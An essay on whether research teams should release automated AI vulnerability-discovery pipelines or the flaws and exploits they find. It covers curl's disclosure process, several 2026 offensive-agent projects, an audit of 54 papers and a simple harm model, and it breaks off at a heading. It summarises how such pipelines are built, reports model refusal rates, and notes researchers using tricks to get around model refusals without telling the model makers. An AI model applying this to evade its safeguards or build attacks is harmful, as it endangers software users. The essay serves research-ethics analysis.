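# Publishing automated attack-discovery pipelines versus publishing the attacks they find

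## What is a discovery pipeline, and what is an artifact?

A discovery pipeline is a system that searches for new attacks or hazards with little human help. An artifact is one specific thing it finds, such as a software flaw, code that exploits the flaw, a toxic molecule, or a genetic sequence. A team that builds a pipeline can publish the pipeline, its artifacts, both, or neither.

Software security illustrates the difference well because AI pipelines already do a lot of work there. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the published evidence, found that by October 2025 AI agents could find flaws in real software, prove they were real and fix them, all without human intervention. In 2026 the number of publicly disclosed flaws more than doubled.

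### One flaw, from discovery to fix

curl is a free program and software library that moves data between computers. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project, estimates in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that perhaps thirty billion copies exist, in phones, cars, televisions and the machines behind online services. On 15 September 2026 Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic sent the curl project a private report of a serious flaw. Tong had found it with OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for checking open-source software (software whose source code anyone may read).

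A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that someone else could turn against its user. Here the worst case was that a hostile server could run its own code on the computer of a person sending it data. To attack someone this way, somebody has to write an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to make a system do what its owner does not want. Writing an exploit can be much harder than finding the flaw. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, considered a successful attack unlikely and expected most attempts to end in a crash, which is why the project rated the flaw "high" and not "critical". However, Tong's report included a working reproducer, a package that triggers the flaw on a test machine, and The Hacker News (2026) reported in *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* that a demonstration had achieved code execution under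 strict conditions.

When it was reported, the flaw was a zero-day, meaning one that has no fix yet, usually because the maker does not know about it. curl's maintainers confirmed the report within hours. They still needed 29 days to ship a patch, the code change that removes the flaw, even after cutting two weeks from their release schedule.

They told the public very little in the meantime. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* requires the team to write the fix for a serious flaw in a private copy of the code and merge it into the public copy no more than 48 hours before release, because anyone can then read the change and work out what it repairs. A week before the release, Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced a high-severity flaw and gave its number in the public catalogue of flaws (CVE-2026-92392), but withheld everything else. Paying support customers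 and the groups that package curl for operating systems were to get an early private warning. On 14 October the project released the patched version along with the details of the flaw.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days. CERT/CC, which has long handled such reports between finders and makers, describes it as a way to reduce an adversary's advantage until the flaw is fixed. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) recounts the old dispute with supporters of full disclosure, who would publish at once to force the maker to act.

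Waiting quietly makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues state this assumption and cite an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. Even after a patch is published, users remain exposed until they install it. In large organisations, a patch for ordinary desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines.

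curl no longer gives every flaw this treatment. In September 2025, when Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, described the procedure, the project received three or four reports a week. By May 2026 it received more than one a day, many of them written with AI. Since 26 October curl has asked finders to report flaws of low and medium severity in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that this gives attackers a slightly longer window, and says the overloaded maintainers saw no way around it.

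### Inside a pipeline

A discovery pipeline for software flaws has four parts. The model is the AI system, normally a large language model, that reads code and suggests where a mistake might be. The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the code and prompts that connect the model to its tools and run it in a loop. The seed library is the collection of earlier methods and results that the pipeline starts from. The scorer automatically tests whether an attempt worked.

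Happe and colleagues point out that a user can often swap the model after the rest of a pipeline is published. The reported success rates of one security-testing agent, cochise, were 16 to 25 times higher with the generation of models that appeared around November 2025. Swapping models matters for any decision about release because the strength of a published harness will change later without further work by its publisher.

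Antiproof, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, shows how the parts fit together. Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026), in *Antiproof*, describe a cycle that runs roughly like this:

1. Propose. The seed library is a dataset of known flaws, built from public reports and fixes. AI agents use it to write detectors, small search programs that each look for one family of mistakes. The detectors then scan a new piece of software and return a list of suspicious places.
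2. Test. For each suspicious place the agents set up a copy of the software in an isolated environment and write a proof, a piece of code that ought to trigger the flaw.
3. Score. A fixed program, which Shakevsky and colleagues call an oracle, runs the proof and checks the result. It checks first for a real violation inside the software, and then for whether an attacker would gain anything from it on a realistically installed system. The model's own opinion of its work does not count.
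4. Keep. Findings that pass go on the list for human review.
5. Repeat. The agents sample what a detector flagged, sort out the false alarms and rewrite the detector. When a new flaw enters the dataset, the detectors change again.

Other teams arrange the blocks differently. *TitanCA* (2026), a project of Singapore Management University and the Singaporean government's technology agency, chains four modules, each filtering the output of the one before. It found 203 confirmed zero-days.

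Outsiders tend to overlook the scorer, but curl's experience shows why it deserves attention. When someone ran Anthropic's Mythos model on curl in spring 2026, the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. *curl up 2026 summary* says that the curl team accepted one after some hours of checking. On 5 November, OSS Scanner, the service that had found the serious flaw of September, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single message, each with a report and a reproducer. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) says that the maintainers accepted five, judged 36 to be ordinary bugs with no bearing on security, and found that three were not bugs at all. The fix suggested in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

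That low rate is partly because curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability. Even so, 41 of the 45 reports identified something that needed fixing. An automatic test can establish that a program misbehaves, but it is harder to establish whether the misbehaviour would ever hurt anyone. The second check in Antiproof's oracle is an attempt to automate part of that judgment. A pipeline's count of "flaws found" therefore depends heavily on its scorer, and a count confirmed by the software's makers is worth much more than an unconfirmed one.

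### Four things a team can publish

"Publishing the pipeline" and "publishing the attacks" are both loose phrases. At least four different things can go out of the door:

- The idea, for instance that language models can write detectors from past flaws and that a fixed test can weed out the bad results. A paper with a block diagram conveys this much.
- The running pipeline: harness, seed library and scorer in a form that a stranger can start up, with a model included or a slot for one.
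- A description of an artifact, such as a notice that a given program has a flaw of a given severity.
- A working artifact, such as an exploit or reproducer that runs as delivered.

Descriptions vary widely in detail. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* notes that some reports only warn of a general problem in a product, while others include example code that attacks the flaw. The curl project covered most of that range in a week. Its notice of 7 October gave almost no detail, and on 14 October it released a full explanation and pointed readers to the original report, which included a reproducer. A patch also describes the flaw, though nobody thinks of it as an attack, because it shows anyone who can read code where the mistake was.

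Nearly all of this material is dual-use, meaning it can be used for protection or science and also to cause harm. A maintainer needs a reproducer to understand what went wrong, and an attacker could start from the same file. Lbath and colleagues divide the work into finding flaws, validating them, writing patches and validating the patches. They class only writing patches as primarily defensive.

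### Where the line blurs

Antiproof's detectors are awkward to classify. The pipeline produces them, so they are artifacts. But a detector takes a new piece of software as its input and returns places where that software may be broken, so it is also a piece of a pipeline, and one that runs without a costly language model behind it. (It still needs the testing and scoring stages to turn a suspicion into a proven flaw.)

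The problem is harder when a team uses a pipeline to search for attack methods. Suppose the search finds an algorithm for writing messages that evade spam filters. The algorithm is a single artifact, found once and perhaps a page long, but every run produces a new attack. The rule "publish artifacts after the fix, withhold pipelines" gives no clear answer here, since there may be no single fix to wait for.

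One useful distinction is whether something has its target built in. An exploit for the September flaw works only on unpatched copies of curl. A detector or an attack algorithm takes its target from whoever runs it, and in that respect it resembles a pipeline, regardless of where it came from.

Pipelines also use published artifacts as input, so an artifact can make later searches easier even after its flaw is fixed. Antiproof's seed library consists of flaws that other people had already published. Stenberg has seen researchers feed curl's flaws and fixes to their models as soon as curl announces them, to look for similar mistakes or for gaps in the fixes. Shakevsky and colleagues mention such a gap in the patch for a flaw in a widely used remote-login program. A second entry in the public catalogue followed four weeks later.

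### A team with twenty flaws

Suppose a university team has built a pipeline of this kind and run it on several popular open-source projects. The pipeline has found 20 flaws. The scorer accepted a proof for each flaw, and none has a patch. The team wants to write a paper and has to decide what it may publish, and when.

For the 20 flaws, the team can at least follow a convention, which is to write to the maintainers, wait for fixes or for the deadline, and then publish. Fixes can take time even when a project has full-time staff, as curl does. Thirteen days after curl received its 45 reports, eleven of the bugs were still open. A pipeline can also produce far more than 20 findings. Antiproof produced 510 proofs from 50 systems, and Shakevsky and colleagues had time to select only 100 for manual review and disclosure. At the time of writing, 12 had received catalogue numbers.

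No such convention covers the pipeline. Happe and colleagues argue that someone who builds a tool for one flaw can contact the maker of the flawed product and hold the tool back until the patch is out, but someone who builds a general agent has no particular maker to contact. They therefore conclude that responsible disclosure is practically infeasible for such agents. That seems right for the pipeline as a whole, but the team can still disclose each flaw the pipeline has already found.

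The two decisions also affect each other. If the team releases its pipeline while the 20 flaws are unpatched, a stranger can run it on the same projects. Language models do not give the same answers on every run, so the stranger might find all 20, half of them, or some that the team missed. If the team waits until all 20 are patched, those flaws are no longer zero-days, but the pipeline can still find another flaw in software whose maintainers have had no warning. If the team never releases the pipeline, other researchers cannot check its results by running it, and maintainers cannot run it on their own code.

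## What do researchers release now, and what do they withhold?

In 2026, several real teams faced the same decision as the imaginary university team with 20 flaws, and they did not agree on what to release. Four recent projects together cover the four possible release postures, where a posture is what a team publishes and what it withholds.

*CHAINAGENT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system that finds combinations of flaws in web applications, published the flaws but withheld the code. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI agents attack Android apps, did roughly the opposite. *Mako* (Narisetty and Kore, 2026) withheld both the code of its authors' company's web-hacking agent and the attacks the agent produced. *Claudini* (2026) published its attacks on language models and the code for evaluating them.

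| | Artifacts published | Artifacts withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline published | *Claudini*: every attack algorithm found, plus the evaluation code | Zhang and colleagues: harness, 13 app environments and 495 automatic checks, but no exploits, run logs or unfixed flaws |
| Pipeline withheld | Wang and colleagues: flaws described after private reports and a delay of at least 90 days, but no source code | Narisetty and Kore: architecture and test results, but no attack code and no tool source |

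The table simplifies what the projects released. Zhang and colleagues did release material on a few flaws that were already public, and both teams that withheld their pipelines still explained at length how those pipelines work.

### Unfixed flaws

The two teams that found new flaws in other people's software treated them in much the same way.

ChainAgent reads the source code of applications written in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites. It looks for chains, in which a flaw that may give an attacker little by itself can give control of the server when combined with another flaw or an ordinary feature of the program. Wang and colleagues ran it on 30 popular applications and found 20 flaws in seven of them. The flaws formed 13 chains, nine of which would let an attacker run code on the server. The team sent the maintainers the details with recommended fixes and withheld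 the findings from the public for at least 90 days. By the time they wrote the paper, nine of the flaws had numbers in the public catalogue, and Wang and colleagues listed the other eleven as fixed. They explain three of the chains in some detail, with excerpts from the vulnerable code, but include no ready-made exploit.

MobileCybench is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems. Its harness gives an AI agent one of 13 open-source Android apps and two hours to write an exploit, then runs the exploit against a clean copy of the app. The scorer is a set of small automatic checks, called probes, that look for things that should never happen, such as one user's account reading another user's private file. Because the probes test for forbidden outcomes rather than particular known flaws, they can detect flaws that nobody knew about when the team wrote the probes. Building and running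 the benchmark uncovered 23 such flaws, including one in the home-automation app Home Assistant that could have let an attacker unlock somebody's front door.

Zhang and colleagues reported all 23 flaws. By September 2026, maintainers had confirmed 12 and patched seven of those. The paper describes only the flaws that are already public, and the team released test cases for five of them. It withheld the remaining test cases, every exploit the agents wrote, and the logs of their runs. The team says the withheld material would give an attacker a working exploit against the app versions in the benchmark. It plans to add the remaining test cases as fixes ship.

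The other two projects had no ordinary zero-days to report. Narisetty and Kore tested Mako on websites built for hacking practice. *Claudini*'s artifacts are attack algorithms, so there was no single patch to wait for.

### The code

The agreement between Wang's team and Zhang's team ends at the code. Both call their systems dual-use, and they drew opposite conclusions.

Wang and colleagues do not release ChainAgent's source code, explaining briefly that the tool could make it easier to find a way to steal data or take control of a server. They do not weigh this against the loss to maintainers of other PHP applications, who might have liked to run it on their own code. The paper still discloses a good deal, including the system's design and how far performance falls when the team removes each main part. It also reports that, with one inexpensive model, the system took under half an hour per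 application on average.

ChainAgent, a withheld pipeline, also relies on attack code that other people published. To give it examples of chains, Wang and colleagues extracted 386 real ones from 7,251 entries in three public collections of attack code. More than half came from Metasploit, a widely used open collection of exploits. When the team removed the part of this knowledge that guides the search for flaws, the number of correctly identified flaws fell from 136 to 109.

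Zhang and colleagues released everything needed to run their benchmark, but the reason they state is thin. They say they weighed the risk as the teams behind two earlier benchmarks for agents that carry out attacks, Cybench and BountyBench, had, and followed those teams in releasing their work. The paper contains a better argument elsewhere. AI agents now send in flaw reports faster than maintainers can read them, and the number sent to one platform that pays for such reports more than doubled between February and May 2026. Maintainers could run each submitted exploit with the benchmark's probes and see at once whether it breaks anything important, but only if the probes are public.

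The benchmark's results suggest that a stranger who downloaded the harness and added a model could often reproduce the withheld exploits. Zhang and colleagues ran five agents and traced their successful exploits to 19 distinct flaws. Four of the 19 were found by all five agents, and three flaws accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs. Withholding an exploit for a flaw that every agent finds probably delays an attacker by little more than the time it takes to set up the harness. Withholding may offer more protection for the harder flaws that only one agent found.

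An outsider using a published harness would also need a model that doesn't refuse the task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 refused in 42.4% of its runs, even though Anthropic had approved the team for security work, and the older Opus 4.8 refused in 25%. The team saw no refusals in the transcripts it had from the other three agents, which used models from other companies. Any one model provider therefore has only limited control over how a published harness is used.

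The fullest argument for withholding a pipeline comes from Narisetty and Kore, whose company, LaunchSafe, sells automated security testing. They tested their pipeline, Mako, on 104 practice websites published by XBOW, which also builds a hacking agent. Each site hides a secret code, newly generated for every run, that an attacker can reach only by breaking in. Mako retrieved all 104 codes, for about $4.61 each. Narisetty and Kore had planned to publish the tools and the exploit chain for every target, but they write that the results changed their minds. They summarise their position as "We publish the science; we withhold the weapon." They argue that because the types of flaw are well known, the web's main protection is the skilled labour an attack requires, and that a public copy of Mako would remove the need for that labour.

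This argument does not depend on zero-days, so it would still apply after every known flaw was patched. But it is hard to know how much it influenced the decision. The paper also calls Mako the company's proprietary core technology and offers partners and investors a private look under a confidentiality agreement, so a firm with no safety concerns might have published the same things.

It is also unclear how much the secrecy protects. Narisetty and Kore's comparison lists BoxPwnr as solving 101 of the 104 targets and Strix as solving 100, and both projects have public code pages. BoxPwnr's page includes records of how its agents solved the challenges, so the withheld recipes for these practice sites probably matter little. The tool library may matter more. Mako has about 180 tools, and the team built or improved about 50 of them during the tests. Narisetty and Kore credit these tools more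 than the model's reasoning. They say Mako solved the eight hardest challenges in a median of two steps because it already had a purpose-built tool for most of them. If they are right, the tool source is the most useful part for an attacker, but outsiders cannot easily check this. Narisetty and Kore concede that some tools contain knowledge specific to the practice sites, so how well Mako would do on unfamiliar sites is an open question.

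The *Claudini* team, which released the most, saw limited potential for serious misuse and believes in open security research.

### An audit of 54 papers

Four projects show that the postures exist, but not how common they are. The best evidence on that comes from Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, who audited 54 papers on AI agents that carry out attacks by themselves. (Both also worked on the ethics paper that argued responsible disclosure is infeasible for general agents.)

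Happe and Cito looked for papers from 2023 to 2026 whose main contribution was a working agent, a system in which a language model chooses attack steps and executes them against a target. A database search in June 2026 returned 215 candidates, of which 35 qualified. Much of this field's work appears only as preprints, which that database covers poorly, so they also searched the papers that cite two early and influential ones. This added 186 candidates, of which 19 qualified.

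Happe and Cito then scored each paper on eleven points. Some came from the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research, and others from the 2026 rules of the main security conferences. For most points, they recorded whether the paper addressed the matter explicitly, partly, or not at all. Happe coded the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models coded the papers again as a check, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

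In 57% of the papers, the researchers acknowledged that their agent was dual-use, but in only 15%, or eight papers, did they report a concrete mitigation. Happe and Cito counted three kinds of step as concrete: reporting a flaw to the product's maker or a bypassed safeguard to the model provider, withholding or restricting the code for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. If general advice such as "harden your systems" also counts, the share rises to 33%. In 91% of the papers, the researchers described how they had protected their own laboratory from the agent, for example by running it in an isolated environment.

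On release itself, the 54 papers divide as follows:

- 21 (39%) published the source code.
- 6 (11%) did not publish the full code but printed offensive prompts in the paper.
- 4 (7%) withheld or restricted the code and gave security as the reason.
- 23 (43%) said nothing about whether anyone could get the system.

Half of the teams released something an attacker could use directly, and very few of the others explained why they hadn't. Of the 43% that gave no reason, some may have worried about misuse, some may have had commercial plans, and some may never have tidied up the code. Happe and Cito calculate that even if all of these teams had withheld their code out of caution, and general advice also counted as a countermeasure, only 70% of the papers would have one.

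Of the 27 papers in the audit that released code or prompts, 70% acknowledged dual use, compared with 44% of the 27 that did not. If anything, the teams that withheld their code seem to have thought less about misuse than those that released it, but the groups are small, so this is suggestive at most.

Only two papers said that better models would make their system more open to abuse. Seven others mentioned future models purely as a benefit. Leaving out the risk seems a serious omission, given how much the agent cochise gained from newer models.

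Nine papers (17%) used some trick to get around a model's refusals, and none reported telling the company that made the model. Such a trick is an artifact in the ordinary sense because it exploits a specific weakness that the company might be able to fix. The only paper that found a new flaw in conventional software did report it to the maker, so researchers apparently don't apply the same disclosure practice to models.

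The coding behind these figures covers only what papers report, and a team may have taken precautions that it never wrote down. Happe and Cito acknowledge this and treat an unreported precaution as a gap in reporting, not as misconduct. The scheme also favours secrecy, because withholding code for security reasons counts as a mitigation and publishing it never does. A team that released its agent because it believed defenders would benefit most would get no credit for that decision.

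Happe and Cito's audit is good evidence on how researchers release attack tools, but its sample makes it weaker evidence on discovery pipelines and almost no evidence on how researchers handle the flaws a pipeline finds. They excluded systems that only generate exploits, and benchmarks, which rules out projects like MobileCybench. They also searched before Mako, MobileCybench and ChainAgent appeared. Only one of the 54 papers reported a new flaw, so the agents in the sample mostly automate known attacks.

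### What the conferences require

Most of the 54 papers predate the 2026 ethics rules of the large security conferences, where researchers hope to publish much of this work. Happe and Cito compared six of these conferences and found that all six may reject a paper on ethical grounds, but their demands vary a lot. Two of the smaller ones, EuroS&P and AsiaCCS, give authors a sentence or two of guidance. NDSS tells authors to anticipate the harm of publishing their research as well as of carrying it out. Four of the six ask for coordinated disclosure of new flaws where it applies, and only two mention dual use, also conditionally.

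None of the six has a separate release rule for pipelines. USENIX Security comes closest, because its guidelines discuss newly found flaws and dual-use advances under different headings. Under the guidelines, authors should report a flaw to the responsible party as soon as they find it, and a paper risks rejection if they have not done so by submission and have no convincing argument for waiting. One example under the dual-use heading is program analysis that speeds up the search for flaws, which fairly describes a discovery pipeline. For dual-use advances, the guidelines ask researchers to think broadly about good and bad effects when they choose a project and when they publish, but do not say what would justify withholding the tool.

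USENIX Security requires authors to share the material behind a paper, including source code, when they submit it. Under its *Ethics and open science policy*, failing to share can lead to immediate rejection, even after conditional acceptance. The call for papers allows exceptions if authors explain them, and one of its examples is keeping adversarial methods away from attackers until defences are in place.

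Conferences call all the code and data behind a paper "research artifacts", so the same exception covers both a pipeline and an exploit it found. The exception suits the exploit, because researchers can say when a patch is out. It is much harder to say when defences against a general flaw-finding system will be in place.

USENIX Security also warns authors that following a procedure from earlier work is not sufficient, since circumstances may differ and an action that was acceptable a few years ago may no longer be. Under these guidelines, Zhang and colleagues would need a fuller argument to support their appeal to two older benchmarks.

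The other large venues give less guidance on tools. The IEEE S&P call for papers, *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*, has no specific guidance on releasing an attack tool. It requires a marked ethics section, which may consist of the word "None". Authors must disclose any flaws to the makers by the deadline for answering reviewers, and a research ethics committee examines papers that reviewers flag. IEEE S&P strongly encourages authors to share their code if their paper is accepted, but does not require it. ACM CCS refers authors to the USENIX Security ethics policy.

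Happe and Cito doubt these rules will close the gap they measured, because a team can satisfy most of them by writing about harm. An agent that runs known attacks in a sealed laboratory finds no new flaws to disclose and involves no human participants, so the stricter requirements don't apply. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask directly how a team will release its system and what defenders can do about it.

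Happe and colleagues go somewhat further in their ethics paper, proposing that every submission include a structured dual-use assessment. It would cover how the benefits divide between defenders and attackers, what safeguards are in place, whether the release can be reversed, and how easily someone else could use the system. For the last two, a team would have to consider its pipeline separately from its exploits, since the answers may well differ. If a project serves both attack and defence, they would put the attacking components behind structured access, which lets vetted or monitored users run a system without receiving a copy.

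## How do the hazards of a pipeline and an artifact differ?

A dual-use assessment of the kind Happe and colleagues propose is worth splitting in two only if pipelines and exploits would get different results. The table compares them on six properties. In this comparison, the artifact is a working exploit for one unfixed software flaw, and the pipeline is complete except for the model, which the user supplies.

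| Property | Working exploit | Discovery pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks it yields | One | An open-ended number |
| Effect of a fix | Removes its value as users install the patch | Removes one of its finds |
| Targets within reach | Unpatched copies of one product | Any software of the kind it can analyse |
| Skill and money to use it | Usually little | Some setup, a cooperative model and a bill for every run |
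| Effect of a better model | None | More finds, with no further work by the publisher |
| Who could get a warning | The maker of the product | Nobody in particular |

The pipeline looks worse on everything except skill and money. But several of these entries are shakier than a table makes them look.

### What each release gives an attacker

Patching one flaw barely reduces the hazard of a pipeline, but a software maker can reduce the hazard to its own code by running the pipeline on it and fixing the flaws it finds. Anyone else who runs the same pipeline with the same model will then find far fewer flaws in that code, until someone adds new code or uses a better model.

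Results from Firefox give a rough idea of how many more flaws a better model can find. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 in a single release when it tested the later Mythos Preview model. Part of the increase may be due to Mozilla searching harder the second time.

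Running a pipeline used to take expertise, and it has become cheap. In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) describe an attack harness of just 630 lines of code. They ran it on a practice network resembling that of a badly maintained small company, starting from a machine already inside. Each account it took over cost an average of $0.11 with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and $0.74 with Claude Opus 4.7. With each model, it captured all three parts of the network in three of five runs. The harness uses known kinds of weakness and does not look for new software flaws, so these figures measure the cost of operating an agent, not of finding a zero-day.

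The user also needs a model that will carry out the task. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 attack tasks. Anthropic's safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt for users without special access, but blocked none for customers vetted to carry out authorised attacks, and the model completed 34 of the tasks for them. The MobileCybench runs suggested that other companies' models may be less restricted.

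A better model makes a published pipeline stronger, but it may not make publishing the pipeline more dangerous, because attackers can use the better model without it. The release decision should depend on how much publication adds to what attackers would have had anyway. Happe and Cito argue that because Cochise is so small, its offensive capability comes from the models, and they note that simple harnesses have replaced complex early ones as models improved. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported finding more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software with Opus 4.6 and no custom harness. If nearly all the capability comes from the model, withholding the harness does little to hinder attackers.

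ChainAgent, which looks for combinations of flaws in PHP applications, is evidence on the other side. Wang and colleagues compared it with Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, on 15 applications, giving both the same model. With one inexpensive model, ChainAgent recovered 185 correct links between attack steps and Codex recovered 42. So a specialised harness can still add a lot on a specialised task. A team deciding whether to release a pipeline could compare it with the bare model in the same way, and would learn more from that than from the pipeline's score alone.

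The table's "none" for exploits also applies only to working exploits. A bare description of a flaw becomes more dangerous as models improve, because a better model is more likely to turn it into an exploit.

### Three kinds of indeterminacy

Happe and colleagues trace the difference to what a publisher can know in advance. They describe traditional security tools as broadly determinate. Someone can list what the tool does, the operator's settings limit what it affects, and only people with the right skills can use it. In their view AI agents loosen all three limits:

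- Behaviour. The model does not act the same way on every run, its reasoning is hard to reconstruct afterwards, and a user can replace it after release.
- Impact. An exploit has one concrete target. An agent gets an abstract goal and a broad set of tools, and Happe and colleagues compare building one to teaching students how to test security.
- Users. People without training can now direct an agent to do work that used to require years of it, so the publisher can't predict how many people will use the tool or how skilled they will be.

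Older tools loosened only one of the three limits at a time. A fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of odd inputs to software to see what breaks, can find flaws nobody predicted. But Happe and colleagues say that running one required the kind of infrastructure defenders have, and that its output is a list of findings that does nothing by itself. Metasploit made exploits available to many more people, but its set of attacks was curated and an operator chose each target. When only one limit loosens, the other two can compensate. Happe and colleagues claim that agents remove all three at once, leaving nothing to compensate.

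I expect this to hold better for some systems than for others, and the paper is mainly about agents that break into computer systems by themselves. Antiproof, the Berkeley pipeline, produces a list of proven flaws for human review. Nobody can predict which products will be on the list, but it does no damage until somebody uses it. In that respect, Antiproof is closer to a fuzzer than to an autonomous intruder.

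The indeterminacy argument also bears on blame. Happe and colleagues imagine a toolmaker who builds in the best available safeguards, and a user who then swaps in a new model that gets around them. They think it is hard to blame the toolmaker for something nobody could reasonably have foreseen. That is fair, but the excuse won't be valid for long, because a team releasing a harness today has every reason to expect a stronger model next year, even if it doesn't know what that model will do.

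Happe and colleagues also rely on the point about impact when they argue that responsible disclosure hardly works for a general agent, because there is no single maker to notify and no patch to wait for.

### Warning people about a pipeline

A fairly good counterexample from long before language models is cross_fuzz, a web browser fuzzer written by Michal Zalewski of Google. He told the makers of all the main browsers about it in July 2010 and released it publicly on 1 January 2011, by which time it had helped to identify about a hundred bugs (Zalewski, 2011, *Announcing cross_fuzz, a potential 0-day in circulation, and more*).

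cross_fuzz's crashes were hard to reproduce, so Zalewski could not easily send each maker a tidy list of flaws. They had to work with the tool. Mozilla fixed around ten crashes from the initial report. In September it built the method into its own testing system, and from then on it found about fifty more bugs. Having the pipeline was worth several times as much to Mozilla as having the first batch of artifacts.

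Microsoft acknowledged the report in July but did not get in touch again until Zalewski wrote in December. It then quickly reproduced several exploitable crashes and asked Zalewski to postpone the release indefinitely. Zalewski refused, partly because Microsoft had not explained the delay and partly because a third party seemed to already know about one of the flaws. Within days of the release, *After cross_fuzz leak* (Ullrich, 2011) linked it to a newly reported flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer.

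*Announcing ref_fuzz, a 2 year old fuzzer* (2010) reports that browser makers learned privately about this earlier tool in 2008, with no deadline for publication, and took until 2010 to fix the last of the serious flaws. In the meantime, other people independently rediscovered several of them.

So it is possible to warn people about a pipeline even when nobody can name a flaw. This was practical for cross_fuzz because only a handful of companies and projects made browsers. A pipeline like ChainAgent can analyse PHP applications from a vast number of makers, many of them tiny, and no researcher could contact them all. I think Happe and colleagues are right about agents that accept any target but too pessimistic about pipelines whose most important targets are few.

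Anthropic has tried this on a much larger scale. In April 2026 it let about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software use Mythos Preview, which it was keeping from the public. This gave them early access to the most important component of a pipeline. In about a month, Anthropic and these partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in June. The Hacker News reports a later count from Anthropic of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July.

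The results for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself, are less encouraging. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or about 12%. Some of the reports were sent without human review, and a patch counted here may not have reached many users. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down. By contrast, companies using Anthropic's scanning product on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, without relying on volunteers or a disclosure process.

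Early access also carries a risk that an ordinary flaw report doesn't. A useful warning about a pipeline usually means handing over the pipeline or letting people use it, so each additional recipient could leak it. Warning several thousand recipients would be hard to distinguish from publishing the pipeline.

### A simple model

A small model helps show what determines how much worse it is to publish a pipeline than to publish one artifact. All its numbers are invented for illustration.

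Suppose that one usable, unfixed artifact does expected harm *h* when a team publishes it. Expected harm means the damage from each possible outcome, weighted by how likely it is. Now suppose the team publishes the pipeline instead, and that attackers could use it to make *N* finds. Defenders run it too, and they fix a share *q* of those flaws before attackers get to them. The remaining share, 1 − *q*, does harm, so the expected harm from the pipeline is

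*N*(1 − *q*)*h*.

With *N* = 24 and *q* = 0.8, defenders get to four fifths of the flaws first, and the pipeline's harm is 24 × 0.2 × *h* = 4.8*h*, nearly five times the artifact's. The two are equally harmful when *N*(1 − *q*) = 1, or *q* = 1 − 1/*N*. With 24 flaws, defenders would have to get to about 96% of them first, and that share rises as the pipeline finds more.

Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers:

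| Case | Harm from the artifact | Harm from the pipeline | Defenders' share at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: *N* = 24, *q* = 0.8 | *h* | 4.8*h* | 96% |
| Patch is out, and a tenth of the harm remains because some users have not installed it | 0.1*h* | 4.8*h* | 99.6% |
| Few attackers can run the pipeline, so *N* falls to 2.4 | *h* | 0.48*h* | 58% |
| A better model doubles *N* to 48 | *h* | 9.6*h* | 98% |

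Coordinated disclosure aims to get attacks patched before publication, and patching makes the gap between the hazards of the two releases ten times larger. If few attackers can run the pipeline, publishing the attacks is more hazardous than publishing the pipeline, at least until a cheaper or better model lets more people run the pipeline. A team that releases a pipeline because it is hard to use is therefore betting that future models won't make it easy to use.

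Nobody has measured *h*, *N* or *q* for a real release, but results from Anthropic's programme give some hints. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited two. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, takes this as a sign that the danger has been exaggerated. That may be true of the average flaw, but the programme reports flaws privately before publishing them, so the figure is weak evidence about the harm from unfixed flaws with a ready-made exploit. The low count also suggests that harm is very uneven, with most finds doing none and a few doing a lot, so a pipeline's average harm per find can hide how harmful its worst finds are.

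Defenders can still win the race when a flaw sits unpatched for months, as long as no attacker finds it, so the 12% patch rate in open-source software is the wrong value for *q*. Other people do find the same flaws, though. By VulnCheck's count, Anthropic had marked about 1,650 of its 37,966 findings as duplicates by November, up from two in early September. VulnCheck had warned that the longer findings wait, the more likely somebody else is to get there first. We can't tell from the duplicate label whether any of those other finders were attackers.

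The model also gives every flaw the same chance of being found. If attackers and defenders run the same pipeline, they will tend to find the same easy flaws, as the MobileCybench agents did, which favours whoever starts first. A head start for defenders raises *q* most for those flaws.

The formula leaves out the good that defenders do by fixing flaws that attackers would eventually have found without the pipeline. It also counts all *N* finds as caused by the release, though attackers might have made some of them with a bare model.

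### Hazards that no one can patch

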